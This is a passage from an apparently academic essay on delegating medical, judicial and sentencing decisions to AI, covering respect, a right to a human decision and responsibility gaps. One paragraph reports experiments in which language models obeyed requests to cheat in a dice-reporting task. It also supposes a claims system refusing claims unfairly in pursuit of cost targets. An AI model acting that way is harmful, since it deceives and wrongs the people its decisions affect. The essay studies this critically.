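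Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, so this is a pro tanto reason.

The second premise requires more than Darwall's definition does. Officials can give full weight to the fact that people are persons without considering anyone individually. A hospital with too few doses of a life-saving drug might hold a lottery. Nobody reflects on what losing would mean for each patient, but many people think a lottery is respectful because it treats every patient's claim as equal. The people who chose the lottery showed respect by choosing it, and a hospital that adopts an AI system because it is the best available for every patient could claim to have shown respect in the same way.

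Susienka anticipates part of this reply, arguing that sending everyone to the same AI court would treat them all alike, but no judge would recognise the defendant as a moral equal in a vulnerable position. This argument is more convincing for courts than for hospitals. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that a criminal punishment, unlike a parking ticket, expresses condemnation. Condemning people means holding them responsible for what they did, and it is strange to leave that to a system that nobody can hold responsible for anything. A diagnosis doesn't express condemnation, so a patient has less reason to mind if no person made it.

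Many human decisions don't meet Susienka's standard either. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A licensed physician signed every refusal, but nobody can grasp what a refusal means for a patient in 1.2 seconds. Susienka can consistently condemn this, because on her account respect is missing whenever nobody takes on the decision. But then people are owed an attentive decision, which a human decision-maker does not guarantee. If an AI system replaced such a doctor, patients would lose no recognition that they now receive. They would lose only the chance that the insurer might later give its doctors time to read their claims.

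Perhaps a doctor could take responsibility for a decision that an AI system reached. Susienka says that merely reporting the system's conclusion is not enough, and that a human being must endorse the judgement for the particular patient. Having a human review the system's decisions seems to meet this requirement, but Susienka doubts that reviewers would override the system often, given the pressure on them to conform. The evidence on overriding also suggests that reviewers who override a good system whenever they disagree with it will usually make its decisions worse. But if they never override it, they hardly seem to be endorsing its judgements.

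Surgeons avoid this problem when they rely on pathologists. A surgeon who tells a patient that a lump is malignant has usually not examined the slide, and could not have read it as well as the pathologist. But the surgeon has decided to trust the report, knows what an operation will mean for this patient, and recommends the operation in their own name. Few people would consider this disrespectful. A doctor could treat an AI system's reading of a scan in the same way, provided that the doctor checks for facts the system lacked and is prepared to stop if something is wrong.

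It is harder for a judge to do this with a sentence, because the judge would have to endorse the claim that ten months is just. A judge who cannot explain why it is just has endorsed only the system's reliability, and no track record can establish that a system is reliable at choosing between values.

### Acting for the right reasons

Another objection concerns motives. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whose work Susienka draws on, argue that there would be something wrong with letting an autonomous weapon choose whom to kill even if it never chose the wrong person. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. Most people would object to an army that knowingly deployed him, so motives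 seem to matter as well as results.

A machine differs from the racist in having no hatred, so Purves and his co-authors add a sociopathic soldier, whom moral reasons do not move at all. They think a machine resembles him because acting for a reason requires attitudes that a machine lacks. They accept that this objection can be outweighed, and that using such weapons might be justified if they made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers.

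The argument carries over poorly to diagnosis. Whether a diagnosis is correct depends on the state of the patient's body. A pathologist who despises patients but reads every slide carefully and correctly does not wrong them in making the diagnosis. Motives matter more when a decision may end a life. Suppose one doctor switches off a ventilator because the patient would have wanted it, and another does so because a friend needs the bed. Even if both patients would have wanted it, the second doctor has treated the patient as an obstacle to someone else's care. An AI system that recommended switching off the ventilator would have neither motive. That is better than having the second doctor's motive, but a relative might still feel that someone should have acted for the patient's sake.

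The people who deploy a system may have the right reasons even if the system has none. A hospital that installs an AI alarm for sepsis does so to save lives. Its reasons concern patients in general, but so do the reasons behind a written protocol that a nurse follows, and few people think that following it wrongs the nurse's patients.

However, a system may respond to considerations that nobody chose. The American health systems that ranked patients by predicted cost wanted to help the sickest people, but that intention does not explain why their program passed over so many Black patients. People who deploy a system can therefore vouch for its individual decisions only if they know what it responds to. Testing can show them much of this, so whether this part of the objection applies depends on how well they understand the system.

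Purves and his co-authors had in mind narrow systems that could not give reasons for their decisions. Language models can generate long discussions of moral reasons, but Eric Posner, a law professor, doubts that the reasons they give are what produced their decisions, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. People's explanations of their own decisions are not always reliable either. Researchers can avoid relying on explanations by changing one feature of a case at a time and observing whether the decision changes.

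### A judge that always follows the law

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way, using an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real case about an army chief convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In one version, the defendant regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other, he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Posner and Saran also varied whether the precedent supported the conviction or pointed towards reversing it.

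The legal question was whether guilt required the defendant to have specifically directed his aid towards the crimes, and his remorse had no bearing on it. The judges were nevertheless more lenient with the sympathetic defendant and gave little weight to the precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in another experiment. Prompts designed to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge failed, according to the 2025 version of *Judge AI*.

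Few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal, so in *Silicon Formalism* Posner and Saran (2026) gave the newer GPT-5 a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had already decided. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and the court sets her damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies, based on where the accident happened, where the two friends live and which court hears the case.

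| Court and its test | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming: the law of the place of the accident | Kansas law, $250,000 | Nebraska law, $750,000 |
| South Dakota: the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, here the shared home | Nebraska law, $750,000 | Kansas law, $250,000 |

The researchers also varied which of the two friends was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This gave eight versions of the case. The judges had 50 minutes and were given both sides' arguments and the full legal sources. They chose the legally correct state 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were correct every time. Sympathy influenced neither the judges nor GPT-5.

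Posner and Saran caution that a departure from the expected answer may not be a mistake. South Dakota's test is deliberately loose, so a judge may legitimately weigh the connections differently. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If about half the judges sat in each imaginary court and those in Wyoming made no mistakes, those in South Dakota would have given the expected answer only about 4 per cent of the time. More likely, many judges also got Wyoming's simple rule wrong.

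Another defence of the judges is legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should depart from the letter of the law for moral or practical reasons. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students, who also follow rules strictly, to be judges. Mercy and a sense of injustice matter in court, but the two experiments provide little evidence that the judges exercised either well. In the car case, their decisions looked almost random. In the war crimes case, they gave weight to remorse when the question was whether the defendant was guilty. If the law entitles a woman to $500,000 and she loses it because of which judge she got, she has the kind of complaint deontologists care about.

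These results do not show that language models will always follow the law so strictly. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which older models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than people and less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. American courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that chatbots matched human views well in some areas but showed worrying trends.

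Existing law does not settle every case. Eric Alston and William Lehr, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), point to cases involving new kinds of facts, vague standards or values with no common measure, and conclude that judging them cannot be reduced to computation. But a human judge can't derive the answer from existing law either, and has to make a choice. The best argument for a human judge here is therefore about authority. Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Somebody has to choose between contested values on behalf of the public, and citizens may reasonably want that to be a person they can argue with and whose appointment they can influence.

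Strict consistency could also stop the law from developing. Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, notes that the law often changes after a series of unsuccessful cases persuades more and more people that it is wrong. If predictions discourage people from bringing such cases, the law may stop changing in this way. Whether an AI system improves judging therefore depends partly on what good judging is. Nathalie Smuha's ideal, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), includes human virtues as well as knowledge of the law, and a test of legal correctness measures only knowledge of the law.

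### Being judged by what other people did

Susienka also writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case". She objects that AI systems instead judge people by statistics about others who resemble them in a few respects.

Eric Loomis made a similar complaint in court. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after the police linked the car to a shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The program rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, but later said the sentence would have been the same without them. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that he could not check the scores because the company kept its method secret.

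In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal, though it acknowledged that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders rather than particular high-risk individuals. The court allowed judges to use the score as decision support, alongside other evidence, as long as the report came with written warnings about the score's limits. But judges could not delegate to the score the decision about whether an offender goes to prison, or for how long.

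The usual reply to Loomis's complaint is that human experts generalise too. A judge who thinks unemployed young men tend to reoffend is also relying on what other people did, and probably remembers a small and unrepresentative sample. Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends such generalisations, arguing that even apparently individual judgements depend on them. Susienka goes too far in saying that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". If 95 out of 100 patients like me survive an operation, that is a good reason for me to have it, even though I can't know from this whether I will be one of the five who die.

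People can still complain if a decision-maker ignores relevant information about them, and COMPAS is open to this complaint. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that it was right about 65 per cent of the time. Ordinary people who read a short description of each defendant did about as well, as did a formula using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. If two facts predict as well as the whole program, the program gains little from its other information about the defendant. A language model can read the entire case file, including a letter from the offender's employer, and the complaint is weaker if the model uses that information well.

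COMPAS also wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) found that among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. The program's developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true. If rearrest rates differ between two groups, an imperfect score generally cannot have equal error rates for both groups and also indicate the same chance of reoffending in each. Someone must therefore decide which kind of fairness matters more.

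Some people have a deeper objection to using predictions in sentencing, and it applies to judges as much as to AI systems. An offender can choose to act differently from others with the same record, so a longer sentence seems to punish the offender for what those others did. The objection is to punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed, which a judge also does by adding two years because the defendant looks dangerous.

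### The vulnerable client

Richard and Daniel Susskind argue in *The Future of the Professions* (2015) that professions exist because nobody has enough knowledge to solve all their own problems. Professionals are expensive, hard to hold to account and often mediocre, so the Susskinds welcome machines that can spread expertise more cheaply. To people who worry about losing trustworthy professionals, they reply that "our primary need is only for a reliable outcome".

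Delacroix objects that this treats a lawyer like a mountain guide. A climber may depend on a guide for survival, but someone accused of murder also risks being seen by everyone only as a murderer, and losing any sense of having a say in who they are. A grave illness or a divorce can have a similar effect. A professional who treats such people as objects, or as children, makes this worse and fails to treat them as moral equals. Delacroix concludes that professions should by default use AI systems that help professionals meet their responsibility to treat people as moral equals, and should not assume that replacing the professional is acceptable whenever the service improves.

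The Susskinds answer such arguments by saying that even if professional work has a special moral character, losing some of it is "a price worth paying" for wider access. Delacroix replies that equal access to expertise and equal respect for clients are both matters of equality, and that well-designed systems can serve both. This is plausible for a law firm that uses AI to give its lawyers more time with clients. But a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer has no professional relationship to protect, and may reasonably prefer good automated advice to none.

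Delacroix also concedes that professionals often fail their clients in this way. A patient chatbot that answers the same question ten times may leave a client with more control than a condescending lawyer would. The client's vulnerability therefore supports a duty about how the whole service treats the client more than a duty about who makes the judgement. A lawyer can let an AI system assess the chances of winning and still help the client decide whether to fight the case. If a firm removes the lawyer, a language model might provide explanations and a chance to talk, but the client would still lack another person's acknowledgement. Susienka's argument also raises the question of whether clients are entitled to that acknowledgement.

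### A duty to use the better method

Deontologists can also argue that a professional has a duty to delegate. In 1932 an American appeals court considered the case of two tugs, one of them the *T. J. Hooper*, that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning could apply to AI:

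1. A professional who takes on a person's case owes that person reasonable care.
2. Reasonable care includes using a substantially more reliable method when one is available at a reasonable cost.
3. For some judgements, letting an AI system decide is such a method, even compared with a professional who uses the system's advice.
4. So a professional who insists on making those judgements personally fails in a duty to the person concerned.

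This differs from the consequentialist argument because the duty is to a particular patient or client, and a professional can breach it even if the decision turns out well. A patient whose doctor missed a cancer could say, "You knew a better way to find out, and you risked my life to use your own judgement." Such a doctor has arguably failed to respect the patient as an end, and that respect is what opponents of delegation want to protect.

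The second premise is convincing for factual questions but not for choices between values. Professionals also have duties other than care. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even when the operation is certain to help, so a more accurate method does not automatically override other claims.

In medicine the duties of care and respect rarely conflict, because a doctor can fulfil them at different stages. The doctor can let the AI system make the diagnosis, then explain it, ask what the patient wants and take responsibility for acting on it. If somebody insists that respect requires a human diagnosis, it matters how much more accurate the AI system is. A slight improvement may not justify distressing a patient, but it is hard to see how respect could require doctors to miss twice as many cancers.

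Sentencing is harder to divide in this way. An AI system could establish what the law allows and what courts did in similar cases, which would help judges treat like cases alike. But deciding how severely to condemn a particular offender is part of the judgement. If only the AI decides this, the judge who reads out the sentence is conveying condemnation that came from someone else or from no one.

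### Whether there is a right

A right to a human decision would be stronger than a reason to prefer one, because a small gain in accuracy or saving in cost would not normally override it. Susienka thinks that such a right exists in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public deliberation should settle which. She cites John Tasioulas and Aziz Huq as examples of others who defend it.

Tasioulas argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023) that discussion of AI judges has focused too much on whether their decisions are correct. People also have an interest in the process, including whether they receive an explanation, whether someone answers for the decision, and whether they and the judge stand in a reciprocal relationship. He concludes that replacing a judge with AI has drawbacks beyond any loss of accuracy, but he does not rule it out.

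Huq is much more sceptical than Susienka's citation suggests. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds for the right: that human decisions are more accurate, that people need a chance to participate and receive reasons, that machine decisions are not properly reasoned or individualised, and that machine decisions harm third parties. He finds that none justifies a general right. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge a faulty system without assuming that a human would do better.

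Huq's case is strong against any argument that values human decisions for what they provide. If people need a hearing and reasons, a court should guarantee both, whether a human or a machine decides, because a human official may offer neither. Language models, which can respond to a person's arguments in detail, make this point stronger than it was in 2020.

Reciprocity is harder to provide without a human decision-maker. A human judge lives under the same laws as the defendant and could one day be a defendant too, which is not true of an AI system, however well it conducts a hearing. If that shared position matters in itself, it supports an objection in principle to delegating the decision. It matters most when the state condemns somebody or takes away their liberty, because the public is then acting against one of its own members. It seems to matter very little when a laboratory classifies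 a tumour. The most plausible moral right to a human decision is therefore narrow, and it may differ from existing legal rights to human review. Accountability for mistakes and the damage that delegation might do to professionals' abilities are separate reasons to involve a person.

### What people's reactions can prove

Experiments show that many people object to machines making decisions, though their reasons vary. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans considered proceedings less fair before an AI judge than before a human one. A hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap. People's judgements of fairness seemed to depend largely on whether they expected the outcome to be accurate and the judge to consider the case thoroughly. This suggests that much of the objection would weaken if people expected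 AI judges to be accurate and thorough.

Other experiments are closer to Susienka's concern. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, gave more than 6,000 people AI-written responses to their own emotional experiences, but told some of them that a person had written the response. People found the responses more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, mainly when the responses expressed shared feeling and care. People seem to want someone to care about them, and not only to say the right words. However, these people were looking for emotional support, and somebody waiting for a scan result may want other things more.

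People sometimes prefer a machine. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making a moral decision from upholding a rule that someone else has chosen, such as a ban on forced labour in a company's supply chain. In five studies, people rated AI more positively than humans in the second role because they thought it had no ulterior motives. The studies concerned companies rather than courts, but they suggest that people do not regard every morally important decision as a human being's job. A defendant who expects a biased judge might well see an AI system as the more respectful option.

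People can feel disrespected when they have not been, as when a patient feels insulted because the surgeon is a woman. They can also be disrespected without noticing, as when a charming doctor deceives them. Surveys of how people feel about AI decisions therefore cannot establish or refute a right to a human decision. They do show how much distress a policy will cause, which matters to consequentialists and to anyone who thinks professionals should avoid hurting people needlessly.

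But customs partly determine which actions express respect. If most people in a country see a sentence set by a machine as a sign that the offender was not worth a judge's time, a government that knows this and uses the machine anyway may insult offenders. This objection would depend on public attitudes. If people came to see human discretion as a source of favouritism, and the machine as a guarantee of equal treatment, the same policy would no longer express disrespect.

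### Telling people and letting them choose

If people have a right to a human decision, they can presumably also give it up. Susienka would not prevent people from having an AI judge if they want one, and gives the example of those who have faced biased treatment. An adult who knows that an AI system will prescribe an acne cream, and could see a doctor instead, has little ground to complain that no doctor decided.

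Consent of this kind requires a real alternative. Keith Magnuson, the Medicare patient in Seattle, could not have consented to the AI's role, because he learned of it only after he had been refused three times. Telling him at the start would have been better, but it would not have been enough if the alternative was to wait many months in pain for a human decision. The same applies to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles a dispute instead of a court. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's lecture, the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI system for this purpose, which is meant to decide cases faster and much more cheaply. If two companies both choose it, probably nobody has been wronged, but an employee who accepted it in the small print of a job contract has agreed in a much weaker sense.

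In court, one person's choice also affects others. An injured driver might want an AI judge while the other driver wants a human, and they cannot both get their choice. Even in criminal cases, where only the defendant would need to choose, the choice could make outcomes less equal. The war crimes experiment suggests that a remorseful defendant would do better with a human judge, and an unpleasant one with a good legal argument would do better with an AI. Letting defendants choose would therefore give likeable ones a way to escape the strict application of the law that the rest do not have.

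People who cannot choose whether a human being decides their case may still be entitled to know whether one did. A defendant who believes that a judge has weighed the evidence is being deceived if the judge has only copied an AI system's conclusion. Litigants have reason to ask, because more than 60 per cent of American federal judges in a recent survey had used AI in their work at least once, and 22.4 per cent used it weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Most of that use was legal research, which need not involve delegating judgement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that an American appeals court has quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

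One federal appeals judge voluntarily disclosed having asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, even though the answer did not decide the case. Pruss and Allen argue that consulting a model about the ordinary meaning of words does not remove the judge's discretion, and the judge still has to choose which question to ask and how much weight to give the answer. Disclosure lets the other judges and the parties challenge those choices, but it cannot make up for a missing hearing. A court that openly refused to consider a defendant's arguments would still wrong the defendant.

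## Who answers when an AI system decides

Suppose a clinic lets an autonomous AI system prescribe for routine infections. A patient with a chest infection already takes simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug. The system prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic that slows the breakdown of simvastatin. The simvastatin builds up and destroys muscle tissue, and the patient is hospitalised with kidney damage. Standard drug references list this combination as one to avoid. The system had caught it thousands of times before, and nobody can find out why it missed it this time.

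The patient asks who is responsible, which could mean any of five things.

| Question | What it takes | The missed interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the injury? | Contributing to it | The system, the clinic that used it and the company that built it |
| Who is to blame? | Acting wrongly without a good excuse | Anyone who was careless, or perhaps nobody |
| Who must pay? | A moral or legal duty to compensate, which may not require fault | The clinic, the company or an insurer |
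| Who is answerable? | Being someone whom the patient can properly ask for reasons, and who must respond | The people who decided to let the system prescribe |
| Who is accountable? | Having to explain oneself to others who can ask questions and impose penalties | The clinic, if a regulator can inspect it and fine it |

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) illustrates accountability with Magna Carta, which in 1215 let 25 barons confront the English king about a wrong, demand redress and use force if he refused. A language model can provide information about a prescription and discuss it, but a penalty would not matter to the model. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) points out that penalties work on officials because people mind losing their jobs or going to prison. A company can retrain its model after a mistake, but this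 repairs the model rather than punishing it.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

The best-known argument about AI and responsibility concerns blame, and Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. Applied to the missed interaction, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
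2. The clinic and the company could neither control nor foresee this particular prescription.
3. The AI system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame either.
4. So nobody is to blame for the injury.

Matthias based the second premise on the fact that some machines keep learning, and so change their own rules, after they leave the factory. He thought society could either stop using such machines, which was unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Most medical AI systems don't learn while in use, because their developers lock the model before release. The premise can still hold, though, because nobody can work out in advance how a large model will respond to every patient.

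One of Matthias's own examples is less convincing. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) describes it as a system for detecting lung cancer whose makers accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Some healthy people then undergo needless treatment. The makers could not have known which people these would be, but they knew there would be some and chose the trade-off, a choice they may or may not be able to defend.

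Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could fairly take the blame if the weapon killed civilians. He argued that such weapons are unjust because respect for an enemy requires that somebody accept responsibility for killing them, and without that "we treat our enemy like vermin" (quoted in Königs, *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, 2022).

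Königs thinks such gaps are rarer than they seem. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is to blame if it injures someone, however unpredictable its movements were. The clinic, too, is to blame if it never tested the system or ignored earlier warnings. A gap can therefore arise only when everybody took due care. But when an ordinary machine injures somebody despite its user's care, the user isn't to blame either, and people call it an accident. Königs asks what kind of conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

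We can also compare the system that missed the interaction with a human doctor instead of an ordinary machine. A doctor who prescribed clarithromycin without checking the patient's other drugs would be negligent. If the system makes the same mistake after the clinic and the company have both taken care, nobody is negligent, so delegation has turned a mistake that would have been someone's fault into an accident. Königs discusses a definition of gaps in blame that relies on this kind of comparison, proposed by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. He objects that whether a human would have been responsible depends on details that the definition leaves open. In this example we can fill in those details, because doctors already have a standard for checking interactions, so some gaps in blame do seem to exist.

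It is debatable whether responsibility gaps matter. One worry is that people will take less care if nobody can blame them. Königs replies that a machine's autonomy never excuses carelessness, so we can still justly blame careless people, punish them and make them pay compensation. Another worry concerns respect for the people whom autonomous weapons kill. Königs thinks that this respect matters much less than saving even one life, and that people can express it in other ways, for instance with monuments to the dead. But a patient whose kidneys were damaged needs an explanation of what happened and why the clinic trusted the system, and somebody can owe the patient that explanation without being to blame.

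### Answering without being to blame

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that AI leaves no responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as follows. Either we can trace the harm to people, who are then responsible, or we can't, in which case it is a mistake to demand that someone be held responsible, because nobody is a fitting target. Tigard also thinks that unexplained decisions are nothing new, since we already hold doctors responsible even though they have biases they don't know about. Ezio Di Nucci adds that delegating doesn't reduce responsibility. In a version of Di Nucci's example, hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget between treatments are as responsible for a bad result as if they had divided the money themselves.

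In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023), Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby respond to those who deny that such AI creates responsibility gaps. A doctor who relied on a system might say that using it was the accepted standard of care. Giubilini reports that Lang and colleagues think this begs the question, because the patient may be asking whether that standard is good enough.

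Giubilini suggests that the two sides have different kinds of responsibility in mind. Suppose an AI system misses a skin cancer. If responsibility means blame, the doctor who used the system may have none. But doctors have always had to explain themselves when their patients come to harm, even if they did nothing wrong, and they still have to when they use AI. They may have a good explanation, for example that the system misses fewer cancers than they would. Anyone who thinks a responsibility gap remains must believe that doctors owed their patients something more, such as a minimum level of accuracy, and must then say how doctors could provide it without the more accurate system. On this view, disagreements about AI and responsibility are largely about what we expect of doctors.

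Giubilini's distinction removes much of the disagreement, but it doesn't establish that a faultless person owes an explanation. It also depends on a doctor having accepted the AI's answer, which doesn't happen when the system is autonomous.

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), tries to fill both holes. Kiener starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would be appalled if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. The parents can ask what happened, and the driver owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. According to Kiener, the driver owes this answer because drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it has no such duty and owes no answer. Kiener concludes that anyone who contributes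 to a harm they had a duty to guard against is answerable for it, even if they did everything right.

On this account, anyone who helps to cause an AI system's mistake is answerable for it, so there are too many answerable people rather than too few. The engineers, the testers, the clinic's managers and the regulators all contributed to the missed interaction, and all had some duty to guard against such harm. In practice the patient cannot question all of them, and picking out one would be arbitrary. The same thing can happen when someone complains to a large company, where each department is partly responsible and refers the caller to another.

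Kiener proposes that when several people are already answerable for an AI system's decision, one of them can volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener and David Enoch have both argued that people can take responsibility by declaring that they do, much as they give permission by consenting. Critics reply that nobody can create responsibility where none existed. Kiener's theory avoids this objection because the volunteer was already answerable. The patient can then fairly demand an answer from the volunteer alone.

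Volunteering can make someone answerable for an AI system's decisions, but a clinic director who says "blame me" does not thereby become guilty of anything. Kiener thinks that a fair system of answerability would leave little need for blame unless an inquiry found real fault. A more practical weakness is that few people will volunteer when lawyers are involved. A clinic could solve this by naming the person who will answer for the system before switching it on, and by giving that person access to the records and the power to suspend the system, so that they can do more than apologise.

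### Choices that nobody should have to carry

Danaher argues that some gaps in responsibility are welcome because of tragic choices. In a tragic choice, moral obligations conflict and any decision involves some wrong, as when two patients need the last ventilator. People can convince themselves that the choice was not tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Passing it to another person usually just moves the burden. Danaher's example is social media moderators, who look at traumatic posts so that other users don't have to. A machine presumably doesn't suffer when it decides, so delegating to it could remove the burden altogether, but only if nobody insists on blaming the people who delegated.

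In 2011 David Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed 40 studies of people who had made treatment decisions for somebody else, usually a relative. At least a third of these people suffered stress, guilt or doubt, often for months or years. Some families who have to choose between aggressive treatment and comfort care might be grateful not to have to make the choice themselves.

Di Nucci would reply that delegating is also a choice, and that the family or the hospital is responsible for it. Danaher answers that this choice can be blameless whatever the outcome. Two farmers who let an arbitrator divide disputed land are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. But the farmers can stop thinking about the decision because the arbitrator takes responsibility for it and can defend it. An AI system does not take responsibility in this way.

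Somebody also has to decide how the system weighs a patient's age against their chance of survival. A committee can do this calmly and in public, which is better than leaving it to an exhausted doctor. It seems right that nobody should be to blame for which patient got the ventilator, but the committee should still have to defend its weights to the family of the patient who did not get it. Danaher's argument therefore supports a gap in blame better than a gap in answerability. It also does not apply to the clinic that missed the drug interaction, because that case had a right answer.

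### Blame and honesty in experiments

Danaher considers the objection that people could use machines to hide their own part in a harm, a practice that Alan Rubel and colleagues call "agency laundering". Experiments suggest that this is a serious risk. Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, and to between 12 and 16 per cent when they could only set the machine a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

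Honesty fell most where people could profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. In other studies, participants gave written instructions to a person or a language model. They did not consistently ask the model to cheat more than they asked the person to, but the models were much more likely than people to obey requests for outright cheating. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but refusals can't help when the instruction is only to aim for profit.

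The finding is more worrying for organisations that profit from particular decisions than for most professionals. Few professionals' pay depends on a die roll, and a doctor has little to gain from lying about a patient's acne. But an insurer can tell a system to reduce costs, and the system could then refuse a claim unfairly without any manager ordering the refusal or even knowing about it.

People who delegate may also escape punishment. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player divide money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to another player. When the other player chose the unfair division, the victims mostly punished that player and largely spared the one who had delegated. In a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), people who had delegated a task that ended in harm to someone else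 avoided punishment more easily if they had chosen a machine than if they had chosen a person, even though a machine can't be punished in their place.

Gogoll and Uhl found in *Rage against the Machine* (2018), however, that people were reluctant to let a machine do a task that affected somebody else, and that observers took a rather critical view of those who did. People may disapprove of someone for delegating to a machine and still punish them lightly when the delegation goes wrong.

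These experiments weaken Königs's answer about incentives. Careless or greedy people may deserve blame however autonomous their machines are, but they are deterred by the blame they expect to receive. If the public wrongly treats the machine as an excuse, delegation can make people behave worse even if philosophers agree there is no responsibility gap.

### When the overseer takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who deserves little of it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting a complex system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operator error became a large part of the explanation, although a control panel light had led the operators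 to think an open valve was shut.

In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the software never identified her as a pedestrian, that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, and that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given her alone the job of watching a car that almost always drove itself, which people do badly. Prosecutors nevertheless decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

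Doctors who check an AI system's work could be in a similar position. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. If the radiologist had worked without AI, 56 per cent sided with the patient. This fell to 50 per cent if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and rose to 73 per cent if the system had flagged it. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they were told how often such flags are false alarms. Expecting more of a doctor who has received a warning is reasonable, but a doctor who knows these figures has a reason to agree with the system whatever the scan shows, because jurors are less likely to side with the patient if the AI made the same error.

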